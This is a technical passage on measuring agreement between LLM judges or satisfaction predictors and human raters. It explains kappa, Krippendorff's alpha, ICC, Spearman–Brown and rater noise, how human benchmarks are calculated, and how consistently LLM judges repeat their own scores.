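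LLM judges often resemble predictor A. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the feedback that human experts considered valid, but they typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so missing most of it barely lowers overall accuracy. A model that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and caught 25% of the invalid feedback would be right 91% of the time, slightly less often than a program that accepts everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

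The F1 score, which many validation studies report, depends on which class the researchers treat as the target:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Predictor A has an F1 of 0.95 when the target class is satisfied conversations and 0 when it is dissatisfied conversations. Predictor B's scores are 0.94 and 0.50. If a study reports F1 without naming the target class, its predictor could resemble either A or B.

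*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging the recall on the two classes, which gives 50% for A and 72% for B. The paper derives this average from Youden's J, the sum of the two recalls minus 1, which measures how much of a real change a predictor picks up. B's J is 0.44. If the share of dissatisfied conversations doubles from 10% to 20%, B flags 14.4% instead of 10%, so it registers 4.4 points of the 10-point rise. A's J is 0, so it registers none of the rise.

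This example also shows that a predictor can get an average right by accident. When 10% of conversations are bad, B misses five bad conversations and wrongly flags five good ones, so its total is correct. When 20% are bad, it reports too few bad conversations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge overestimates the share of correct answers when the true share is below 75% and underestimates it when the true share is above 75%.

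However, balanced accuracy isn't right for every purpose. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 AI responses, of which 83 contained one. The first judge found 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, and the second found 47 and raised 69. The second judge has higher accuracy and F1, but the first has higher balanced accuracy, and Collot and colleagues consider the first the correct choice for comparing AI models. But a support team that has to read every flagged conversation might reasonably choose the second, because its precision (the share of its flags that are right) is 41%, compared with 32% for the first.

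### Measures for scores on a scale

On a five-point scale, the size of a miss matters. Quadratic-weighted kappa squares the difference between the two scores, so a miss of two points counts four times as much as a miss of one:

weighted kappa = 1 − D_o / D_e

Quadratically weighted kappa is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average squared difference between the predictor's and the human's scores for the same conversation, and D_e is the average squared difference after shuffling one set of scores at random. Small disagreements therefore count less than large ones. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, the criterion with the most disagreements still had a weighted kappa of 0.912, because the raters were never more than one level apart. But weighted kappa can be low despite close agreement when ratings are lopsided. Two annotators in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a weighted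 kappa of −0.11 on one quality, although they gave the same score 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart. This can happen when both raters nearly always choose the same score and choose a different one on different items.

Krippendorff's alpha has a very similar formula:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_e, however, comes from pooling all the ratings, whoever gave them, and comparing every possible pair. Alpha therefore works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) singles out alpha, along with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, because of this flexibility. To measure disagreement, researchers can use squared differences for scores or count every mismatch as 1 for labels. In the skewed example, alpha is −0.05 for A and 0.45 for B, almost the same as kappa.

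Gwet's AC2 adds partial credit to AC1. With the quadratic weights in *PrivDev* (2026), two scores earn a credit of

w = 1 − (difference between the scores / range of the scale)²

so on a five-point scale a miss of one point earns 0.94 and a miss of four earns 0. The observed agreement p_o is then the average credit. For K possible scores, the chance term is

γ = T / (K(K − 1)) × Σ π_k(1 − π_k)

where T is the sum of the credits for all K² pairs of scores and π_k is the average share of ratings at score k. Without partial credit, T equals K, which leaves the formula for AC1 with several categories in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*.

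When ratings bunch together, AC2 can be high even if raters agree only by chance. Suppose two raters choose at random, each giving a 5 to 60% of conversations and a 4 to the rest. They give the same score 52% of the time, and their weighted kappa is 0, but their AC2 is 0.95. Pradhan and colleagues recommend AC2 for skewed ratings because they think alpha understates agreement there, but this example shows that AC2 can overstate it. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) built an agent that asks about users' expertise. For ratings that include satisfaction, they report an AC2 of 0.72 between people and 0.79 between people and LLM judges. Their participants' average satisfaction with the agent was around 4.5 out of 5, so the ratings may well have bunched near the top, and AC2 alone can't show how well the judges identified the less satisfied users.

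Correlations measure whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's version is

r = covariance of the two sets / (standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)

and is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, with tied conversations sharing a rank, so it depends only on the order. Both ignore whether the predictor's scores are too high or too low overall. They also ignore whether its scores are too bunched: a predictor that turns every 1 into a 2.5 and every 5 into a 3.5, with the scores between evenly spaced, has a perfect correlation.

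The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats each rating as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the conversation, an effect of the rater (some are stricter) and random error. The absolute-agreement version for a single rater estimates

ICC = conversation variance / (conversation variance + rater variance + error variance)

so both an offset and random error lower it. The consistency version leaves out the rater variance and forgives the offset. Software usually works from mean squares, which measure how much the averages for the conversations (MS_C) and for the raters (MS_R) vary, and how much variation is left over (MS_E). For n conversations and k raters, the absolute-agreement version is

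ICC(A,1) = (MS_C − MS_E) / (MS_C + (k − 1) MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E))

The formula for the average of all k raters is

ICC(A,k) = (MS_C − MS_E) / (MS_C + (MS_R − MS_E)/n)

This second figure is normally higher, as it was for Müller and colleagues' crowd workers, so a study that reports an ICC needs to specify which of the two it used.

The last two measures are in points on the scale:

mean absolute error (MAE) = average of |predicted score − human score|

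root-mean-square error (RMSE) = square root of the average of (predicted score − human score)²

RMSE gives large misses more weight than MAE does. A predictor that is one point off on every conversation has an MAE of 1 and an RMSE of 1. One that is right on three conversations out of four and four points off on the other also has an MAE of 1, but its RMSE is 2. Both measures can make a predictor look accurate even if it hardly distinguishes between conversations. If 90% of users give a 4 and 10% give a 2, a predictor that always gives 4 has an MAE of only 0.2.

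### A predictor that is always one point too high

A predictor that is always one point above the human rating has a correlation of 1 and an exact agreement of 0. To see how it scores on the other measures, suppose humans give 20 conversations a 2, 20 a 3 and 20 a 4. Predictor C is always one point too high. Predictor D is one point too high on half the conversations at each rating and one point too low on the other half.

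| | Predictor C | Predictor D |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% |
| MAE | 1 | 1 |
| RMSE | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Average error | +1 | 0 |

Subtracting one point from each of C's scores makes them perfect, while D can't be improved without better information. Yet the first five measures are the same for both, and alpha ranks C below D. The correlations show how good C could be, but not that its scores are always wrong. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest calculating both versions of the ICC, because a consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC reveals an offset. In Bloomberg's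 results, LLaMA2-70B had the lowest exact agreement but the second-highest Spearman correlation, which would fit a judge that ranks items fairly well but uses the scale differently from people.

The offset makes no difference if a company only wants to rank conversations, for example to have staff read the worst 50 each week. But if the company sends an alert for every score of 2 or below, it will miss the conversations that people rated 2, because C scores them as 3. The offset also makes the reported average a full point too high, though changes in the average over time would still be right as long as the offset stays the same.

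In practice, the offset between predicted and human scores often varies along the scale. A predictor can't score a conversation too high if the user gave it the maximum rating of 5, and one that avoids extreme scores will rate bad conversations too high and good ones too low. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, show data with this second pattern and a Spearman correlation of 0.94. They recommend a Bland–Altman plot, which plots the difference between two scores against their average. The pattern then appears as a slope, while a constant offset appears as a flat band of points above or below zero.

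### Turning five points into two classes

Many studies reduce a five-point scale to "satisfied" and "dissatisfied", but they don't all draw the line in the same place. Ferreira and colleagues counted a 3 as positive, while the scoring guide in PersTurnBench puts it on the dissatisfied side. The choice can decide which predictor looks better, as C and D show:

| Ratings that count as dissatisfied | Agreement, C | Kappa, C | Agreement, D | Kappa, D |
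|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 67% | 0 | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 67% | 0.40 | 67% | 0.25 |

With the first line, D is better because C never finds a dissatisfied user. With the second line and the same scores, C is better than D and finds half of the 40 dissatisfied users without a false alarm. Exact agreement also rises from 0% to 67% for both predictors, only because many of their wrong scores fall on the same side of the line as the human ratings.

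Splitting ratings into two classes also distorts the size of errors. If 3 and above counts as satisfied, and a person rated a conversation 3, a prediction of 2 counts as wrong although it is one point off, while a prediction of 5 counts as right although it is two points off. Two classes make sense when the company will choose between two actions based on the score, and the dividing line should be where the action changes. Researchers should choose that line before seeing the results and also report a measure on the full scale.

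### An experiment on rating scales

The grading scale can also affect agreement. In an experiment from January 2026, Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*) had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came in equal numbers from six existing datasets, covering the similarity of two sentences, toxic language, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot answers. The students scored every item on every scale, in random order, with about a week or more between scales. Both groups could give fractional scores, so 3.5 out of 5 could express the same opinion as 7 out of 10.

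The researchers averaged the students' scores and the LLMs' scores for each item and calculated the absolute-agreement ICC between the two averages:

| Measure | 0–5 scale | 0–10 scale | 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC between the student average and the LLM average | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| MAE between the two averages, as a share of the scale | 0.111 | 0.122 | 0.115 |
| Panel ICC of the students with each other | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
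| Panel ICC of the LLMs with each other | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.947 |

Li and colleagues conclude that people and LLMs agree best on the 0–5 scale. Their evidence that 0–5 is better than 0–10 is stronger than their evidence that it is better than 0–100, where the difference is only 0.013. The best scale also varied by task. It was 0–100 for sentence similarity (0.928, against 0.905 on 0–5) and 0–10 for chatbot answers (0.570, against 0.517). With 25 items per task, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

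The ICC varied much more between tasks than between scales. On the 0–5 scale, it was about 0.9 for sentence similarity, toxicity and moral choices but between 0.52 and 0.58 for truthfulness, summaries and chatbot answers. The average across the six tasks is 0.72, well below the 0.853 for all items together. Mixing tasks probably raises the overall figure because some kinds of item score much higher than others, and a judge can raise its ICC by reproducing those broad differences. Similarly, a satisfaction predictor tested on a mixture of simple order queries and angry complaints could have a high ICC just by telling the two apart. Reporting the ICC for each type of conversation would reveal this.

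The chatbot answers are the closest of the six tasks to a test of satisfaction prediction, though no task asked how satisfied a user was. They show why a small error isn't enough. They had the lowest MAE of any task on the 0–5 scale, 8.5% of the range, and the lowest ICC, 0.517. Sentence similarity had a larger MAE, 10.2%, but an ICC of 0.905. When items differ little in quality, a judge's scores can be close to the human scores even if the judge can't tell better items from worse ones.

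Changing the scale also changed how some LLMs scored the same answer, even after Li and colleagues converted all scores to a common range. For chatbot answers, Llama 3.3 70B's scores had an ICC of 0.868 across the three scales, but Mistral 7B's had an ICC of only 0.479. A company that switches its LLM judge from a 1–5 scale to a 0–100 scale should therefore validate it again instead of just rescaling the scores.

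### Matching the measure to the use

A company should choose which measures to report based on how it plans to use the predictor. For alerts, it needs to know how many unhappy users the predictor misses and how many alerts are false. For ranking, only the order of the conversations matters, especially at the bottom of the list. For tracking an average, errors on single conversations matter much less if they cancel out. Predictor D, for example, is wrong on every conversation, but its average is exact. But an average error close to zero may not last if the mix of conversations changes, as with predictor B.

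A predictor can agree closely with human ratings and still compare two agents unfairly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that LLM judges with a quadratic-weighted kappa as high as 0.90 could still produce far too many false differences between systems.

| Use | Measures to report | Measures that can mislead on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting staff to single bad conversations | Recall and precision on dissatisfied conversations at the score that triggers an alert, with the number of dissatisfied conversations in the sample; kappa as a summary | Percent agreement and AC1, which predictor A passes; correlation, which ignores where the alert threshold falls |
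| Ranking conversations, for example to choose which ones to review | Spearman correlation; the share of truly bad conversations among those the predictor ranks lowest | Exact agreement, MAE and weighted kappa, which penalise a harmless offset |
| Tracking an average score | Average error, with its sign; a Bland–Altman plot; both versions of the ICC | Correlation, which ignores an offset; MAE, which counts errors that cancel out |
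| Tracking the share of satisfied users | Recall on both classes and Youden's J; the difference between the predicted and actual share | Percent agreement; F1 for the satisfied class |

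## How disagreement among raters is turned into a human benchmark

Researchers get a human benchmark by comparing raters with each other, using the same statistics that compare a predictor with a rater. The benchmark depends a lot on how they calculate it. For raters who correlate at 0.50 with each other, the calculations below give anything from 0.50 to 0.82. The benchmark also depends on why the raters disagree, because extra raters or better instructions remove only some kinds of disagreement.

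### Why raters disagree

The three annotators in the refund example gave the conversation 4, 5 and 3. The third annotator might have given a 4 on another day, might be strict with every conversation, or might mind a ten-day wait more than the others do. Or the instructions may not have said whether to count the wait against the agent.

Raters can contradict their own earlier judgments. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five annotators each rescored 60 photographs five months later, and their new scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with their old ones. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman describe people who marked metaphors in a text and withdrew some of the marks when they looked again four to eight weeks later.

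Large differences in strictness can have little effect on a comparison if every rater scores every item. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people scored proposals from creative teams, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 for the strictest to 5.36 for the most lenient. Krippendorff's alpha, which counts such differences as disagreement, was close to zero, yet the raters' scores for the teams had correlations of 0.35 to 0.55. Every rater scored every proposal, so the strictest rater lowered all the teams' averages equally. If a company instead gives each conversation to whichever annotators are free, a conversation can get a low average just because one of its annotators was strict.

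Differences in taste between annotators are harder to handle than differences in strictness because they change the ranking of the conversations. An annotator who dislikes long replies will give low ratings to some conversations her colleagues like, but agree with them about the rest.

When the instructions are unclear, agreement can rise sharply once raters settle what the question means. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective 250 texts were. No two annotators' scores correlated above 0.24 at first, but two annotators reached 0.68 when they scored the same texts again. They then agreed with each other more than with their own earlier scores, which suggests that their idea of the task had changed. Part of the rise may be a statistical effect, because the researchers grouped the texts by how far apart the first scores were, and very large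 gaps tend to shrink when texts are scored again.

Four annotators in *VariErr NLI* (2024) judged what one sentence implies about the truth of another. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they reviewed their own labels, and to 0.69 after they reviewed each other's. The first increase is better evidence that some of the initial disagreement came from mistakes, because discarding labels that other people reject is bound to increase agreement. After both reviews, some items still had more than one accepted label.

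A human benchmark can change even when the rated material stays the same. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites SummEval, a collection of 1,700 machine-written summaries with human ratings, where agreement between experts was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second. A predictor could exceed the benchmark from the first round and still fall well short of the one from the second.

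### Asking the same people twice

Having people rate the same conversations twice can separate inconsistency from lasting differences in taste, provided enough time passes for them to forget their first answers. The correlation between different people's ratings estimates the share of variation that comes from what all raters see in a conversation. The correlation between one person's first and second ratings will be higher because it also reflects her own taste, and the difference between the two correlations is the share due to lasting taste. The remaining share, 1 minus her correlation with herself, is inconsistency.

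In the photograph study, ratings from different people correlated at 0.67, and repeat ratings from the same person correlated at 0.79. This implies that about 67% of the variation was shared across people, 12% reflected lasting individual taste, and 21% was inconsistency. The split is rough because only five people repeated the task, but it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between people came from individuals rating inconsistently. Correlations don't measure how strictly each person rates, but researchers can see that from each person's average rating.

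To find out whether unclear instructions are causing disagreement, researchers would have to clarify the guide and see whether agreement rises. Having annotators rate the same conversation twice isn't enough, because an annotator who takes a vague guide to mean that a long wait counts against the agent will probably read it that way both times, and her interpretation will look like personal taste. Even a clearer guide may not raise agreement. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to increase their agreement.

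Gordon's team built a method on repeat ratings for tasks with labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They assume that each person has a primary label for each item, the one she would give most often if she could answer many times without remembering. The method then works like this:

1. Estimate how often people stray from their primary label. If the chance of straying is p each time, two labels from the same person differ when exactly one of them strays, which happens with probability d = 2p(1 − p). Researchers observe d in the repeat ratings and solve for p = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.
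2. Correct the observed split. If a share s of annotators chose a label, the estimated share who hold it as their primary label is (s − p) / (1 − 2p), or zero if that comes out negative.
3. Draw a new set of labels from the corrected shares and score the classifier against those, so that it gets credit in proportion to the number of people who would agree with it.

The main example is a set of 1.8 million online comments with about 100,000 repeat labels. On comments with a split of about six to four, people contradicted their own earlier label 29.1% of the time, which implies that the chance of any one label being a slip is p = 0.176. For a comment that six of ten annotators called toxic, the share corrected for slips is (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%. Slips explain some of the apparent disagreement, but about a third of people would still disagree with the majority.

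Classifiers can score much lower against individual raters' labels, even after correction for slips, than against the majority label. A program that always gives the majority label is perfect by the usual standard, but its ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a non-toxic one, was 0.73 against the corrected labels. A real classifier fell from 0.97 to 0.73. Without the correction, the majority program would have scored 0.70, so most of the disagreement was lasting. Gordon and colleagues found the same for ratings of adult content, where the correction raised the majority program's accuracy only from 79.1% to 79.5%.

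The method needs real repeat ratings to work well. Gordon and colleagues also offer a way to estimate p without them, by looking for patterns across annotators. On the adult-content data, this gave an estimate of 0.226, compared with 0.054 from people who had answered twice. When they tested the whole procedure on 577 comments that some people had labelled three or more times, it moved accuracy 27% closer to the figure based on those people's most common answers, leaving most of the error in place. The procedure also treats every change of mind as a slip, although a person who wavers between "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" might accept either.

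Researchers seldom have data on how consistently an annotator labels the same item when shown it again. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reviewed work on language technology and found that studies rarely report this.

### A true value plus noise

Most benchmarks rest on a simpler model that doesn't need repeat ratings. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, sets it out for essay marking, and it applies equally to conversations:

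rating = true value + noise

The true value is the average rating the conversation would get from everyone who might have rated it. The noise is the difference between one rater's rating and that average. Under the model's assumptions, the noise averages zero, is unrelated to the true value, and is independent across raters.

When annotators rate the conversations, the "true value" is the average annotator's opinion, not the user's. An annotator's lasting preferences count as noise, just as the effects of a bad day do, because both move her ratings away from the average.

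Single-rater reliability, r, is the share of the variation in one person's ratings that comes from the true values:

r = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise)

It is also the correlation to expect between two raters, since the true value is all that their ratings have in common. Averaging k raters leaves the true value alone and divides the variance of the noise by k. Putting that into the definition gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of a panel mean:

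reliability of the mean of k raters = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Raters in the panel | r = 0.30 | r = 0.50 | r = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The mean rating from about five of Müller and colleagues' crowd workers had a reliability of 0.69, close to the 0.68 in the first column of the table. Each additional rater improves reliability less than the one before. To reach 0.90, a panel needs nine raters if r is 0.50 and 21 if r is 0.30.

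Like the ICC, r depends on how varied the conversations are. Suppose the true values and the noise both have a variance of 0.5, so r is 0.50. If the same people then rate only angry complaints, whose true values have a quarter of that variance, r drops to 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.20, even though the raters are just as careful. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar problem with a related statistic, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist go together. On one set of responses, the statistic was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts, so it reflected the responses rather than the quality of the judge.

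Noise is probably not spread evenly over the conversations either. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman propose a model, similar to the one behind Gwet's AC1, in which annotators agree on easy items and label hard ones at random. Suppose two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items and use two labels equally often, for a kappa of 0.8. Under this model, about 200 items are hard, and the annotators agreed on half of those by chance. About 100 of the 900 agreed labels would then be worthless, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

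### Three ways to calculate the benchmark

Take raters with r = 0.50 and noise that behaves as the model says.

The simplest benchmark is the average correlation over all pairs of raters. It estimates r, so here it is 0.50.

Another is to correlate each rater with the mean of the others and average the results. If the reference panel has three people, its mean has a reliability of 0.75. The expected correlation between one further rater and that mean is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

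√(0.50 × 0.75) = 0.61

This is higher than 0.50, although the raters are no better, because averaging has removed much of the noise from the reference while the single rater's noise remains. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) used this kind of benchmark for 16 language models in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, with about 17 human ratings per question.

Researchers can also split the panel at random and correlate the two halves' mean ratings. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) plotted this comparison for two groups of volunteers who rated replies in dialogues. The correlation estimates the reliability of half the panel. If it is 0.75 for two groups of three raters, the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 gives a reliability of 0.86 for all six together.

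| Calculation | Result when r = 0.50 | What a predictor would have to equal |
|---|---|---|
| Average over pairs | 0.50 | One person, with one other person as the reference |
| Each of four raters against the mean of the other three | 0.61 | One person, with a panel of three as the reference |
| Three raters' mean against another three's | 0.75 | A panel of three, with a panel of three as the reference |
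| Each of three raters against a mean that includes her own rating | 0.82 | Nothing useful |

The mistake in the last row occurs in practice. When a rater's own score is part of the mean, her noise is in both of the numbers being compared, which raises the correlation. If three people rated at random, each person's scores would have a correlation of 0.58 on average with the mean of all three. The study behind the FED dialogue data, *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020), measured agreement by correlating each of five annotations with a mean that included it. With five annotations, random ratings would give about 0.45.

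The FED researchers had also cleaned the data first, dropping the annotation furthest from the mean if it was more than half a standard deviation away. The furthest of five ratings is always that far from their mean unless all five are equal, so the rule deleted a dissenting rating every time anybody dissented. The high agreement that followed is therefore weak evidence that the questions were clear. Discarding whole annotators for low agreement, as the researchers on the 2016 dialogue study did before reporting kappa, raises the benchmark in the same way, although some of those annotators may have been careless.

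### The same reference for the predictor and the human

A fair comparison requires scoring the predictor and the human against the same reference, on the same conversations and with the same statistic. Suppose a predictor correlates at 0.61 with the mean of three annotators, who correlate at 0.50 with each other. A similar fourth annotator would also correlate at 0.61 with that mean, so the predictor performs as well as one annotator on this measure. Comparing 0.61 with 0.50 would wrongly suggest that it performs much better.

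Uto trained a model based on BERT, an older language model, to score essays by English learners. Two people had marked each essay on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. Uto measured agreement by quadratic-weighted kappa, which behaves much like a correlation when the two sets of scores have the same average and spread. On average, the two people agreed with each other at 0.50, and the model agreed with the mean of their scores at 0.54. The model's agreement was the higher of the two on five of the six traits. However, Uto estimated that one more human marker would agree with the two-person mean at 0.58, and the model fell short of this estimate on every trait.

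The predictor and the human raters should be scored against means of the same number of ratings, but this rule is easy to break by accident. With only three raters, each rater is compared with the mean of the other two, which has a reliability of 0.67, and the expected correlation is 0.58. If researchers then score the predictor against the mean of all three, a predictor no better than a person gets 0.61. They can avoid this by scoring the predictor against each of the same two-person means and averaging the results. The difference hardly matters in a large panel, such as Wan and colleagues', where the means were of about 16 and 17 ratings.

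The right human benchmark depends on how a company rates conversations now. If one annotator reads each conversation, the company should check whether the predictor does as well as one annotator. If it averages three annotators' ratings, matching one isn't enough, and the half-against-half figure is the relevant benchmark.

### A check with 80 raters

Few studies have enough raters to test these formulas. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used an archive in which about 80 trained raters scored 140 recordings of people speaking English, nearly all of them learners. For fluency, the mean of all the raters had a reliability of 0.979. Working backwards through Spearman–Brown gives a single-rater reliability of 0.371. The formula then predicts that one rater will correlate with the panel mean at

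√(0.371 × 0.979) = 0.60

and the measured average was 0.62. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.39 on average, also close to the 0.37 that the model implies. These people had training and a shared scale, and two of them still agreed rather poorly, while their joint average was almost free of noise.

The match is reassuring, but it is a weaker test than it looks because Uehara calculated the reliability and the measured correlation from the same ratings. If all raters spread their scores equally widely, one figure follows from the other by algebra. The check shows that real raters are similar enough for the formula to be useful, but it can't show that their noise is independent.

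The raters also varied widely in quality. The median rater's correlation with the panel was 0.73, well above the mean of 0.62, so a minority of poor raters must have pulled the mean down. Uehara's scoring program reached 0.82, which exceeds both figures, and beat 81% of the raters. A program at 0.68 would exceed the mean but not the median. Reporting the percentage of raters that a predictor beats avoids having to choose between the mean and the median as the benchmark.

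### When raters share a bias

The model fails if raters err in the same direction on the same conversations, because averaging their ratings can't remove a shared error. Uto names this as a limit of the method.

Suppose that 30% of the variation in annotators' ratings reflects how satisfied users were, 20% reflects a habit all annotators share, such as rewarding polite agents, and 50% is independent noise. Two annotators' ratings still correlate at 0.50, so every benchmark above stays the same. Under the model, the mean of three annotators' ratings correlates with the true value at √0.75 = 0.87, which is also the highest correlation a predictor can attain. But the mean's actual correlation with users' satisfaction is 0.67. Adding annotators could raise this to at most 0.77, even as the reliability of their mean approached 1.

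Researchers cannot tell from annotators' ratings alone whether the annotators agree about users' satisfaction or about something else, so they have to compare those ratings with another source, such as the user ratings in the TWIZ-v2 study. In that study, ratings correlated at 0.70 among annotators and 0.24 between annotators and users. If both groups had measured the same thing with independent noise, the reliability of the users' ratings would be only about 0.08, since √(0.70 × 0.08) is about 0.24. It seems unlikely that 92% of the variation in users' ratings is noise, so much of the annotators' agreement was probably about something other than the users' satisfaction.

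### LLM judges disagree with themselves

An LLM judge adds its own noise, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random and can score the same conversation differently each time. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each with the same prompts and settings, and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently each model agreed with itself. They tested the models on deciding whether a summary is faithful to an article and on choosing the better of two chatbot conversations (the MT-Bench data).

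| Judge | Self-agreement, summaries | Self-agreement, chatbot conversations | Accuracy on summaries, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The accuracy columns give balanced accuracy against human labels. On the chatbot conversations, even Qwen3 gave the same answer in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Agreement between different people on these conversations was 0.48. Two of the models were therefore more consistent with themselves than people were with one another, but this is a low standard. The people were asked only once, so their consistency with themselves wasn't measured.

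Majority voting improved all three models by one to three points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off randomness hurts accuracy, but the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no bigger than the usual variation between runs. A safer interpretation is that turning it off makes a judge's ratings more consistent but not more accurate.

The noise model shows how much a judge's inconsistency can lower its correlation with human ratings. Suppose a judge would correlate at 0.61 with a three-person panel mean, as a human rater does, if its random variation were averaged out. If its scores have a reliability of 0.56 from run to run, a single run will correlate at only 0.61 × √0.56 = 0.46. The average of three runs would correlate at 0.54. A company that validates the average of several runs but uses only one in production is therefore using a worse predictor than the one it tested.

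How consistently a model scores the same answers varies widely between models and settings. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score answers 50 times each and found intraclass correlations of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.98 with its randomness set to zero, and 94% of its scores were identical across three runs.

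A judge that can't repeat its own scores is unlikely to be accurate. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compared hundreds of combinations of model and prompt that rated patients from their conversations. Combinations with more consistent scores across runs also tended to identify depression better, with a correlation of 0.76. Consistency among the scores for different symptoms was almost uncorrelated with how well they identified depression (0.02), apparently because a halo effect makes those scores consistent whether or not the general impression of the patient is right.

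High consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLM judges each scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times, so the variation in scores could be split by source. Differences between essays, including their set topics, accounted for 60%. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 17%, their lasting disagreements about particular essays or topics for 15%, and random variation between runs for 8%. Averaging many runs of one judge removes the random variation, but not the effects of its strictness or its lasting views of particular essays or topics. The strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, although all 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores.

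Averaging different judges would even out much of the difference in their strictness and taste, but not a bias they share. Sunkavalli tried eleven of the judges on four sets of English essays, and each judge gave lower average scores than the trained human raters on all four.

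## Why a predictor can agree with people more than they agree with each other

A predictor that gives a score in the middle can be closer to human annotators than they are to one another. In the refund example, the predictor was 0.67 points away from the three annotators on average, while they were 1.33 points away from each other, even though no predictor could have matched all three. Human-human agreement is therefore not the highest score a predictor can reach, although many researchers have treated it that way, reasoning that a program can hardly do better if people can't agree on how satisfied a customer was.

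### Noise from one rater instead of two

The difference between two annotators' ratings of a conversation includes noise from both people, while the difference between a predictor's rating and an annotator's includes one person's noise and the predictor's own errors. If those errors are smaller than a typical annotator's noise, the predictor agrees with each annotator more than the annotators agree with each other.

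The previous section modeled a rating as a true value plus independent noise. Under that model, two annotators correlate with each other at r because each correlates with the true value at √r, and √r × √r = r. A perfect predictor outputs the true value itself, so it correlates with an annotator at √r. If r is 0.50, this correlation is 0.71. The mean of three annotators then has a reliability of 0.75, so a perfect predictor correlates with it at √0.75 = 0.87. These are the highest correlations any predictor can attain with these ratings.

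| | Correlation with one annotator | Correlation with the mean of three |
|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| A predictor observed at 0.70 against the mean | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| A perfect predictor | 0.71 | 0.87 |

The predictor in the middle row does better than a single annotator but falls well short of the maximum. A company that mistook 0.61 for the limit would think its predictor could not be improved.

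Researchers can also set the limit too low by omitting the square root. Wan and colleagues use the reliability of the panel mean as the upper bound on an ideal model's correlation, but under the noise model the bound is the square root of that reliability. The difference is large with three annotators (0.75 against 0.87) but probably small with about 17 ratings per question, as in their study. If r were 0.50 there, the two figures would be 0.94 and 0.97.

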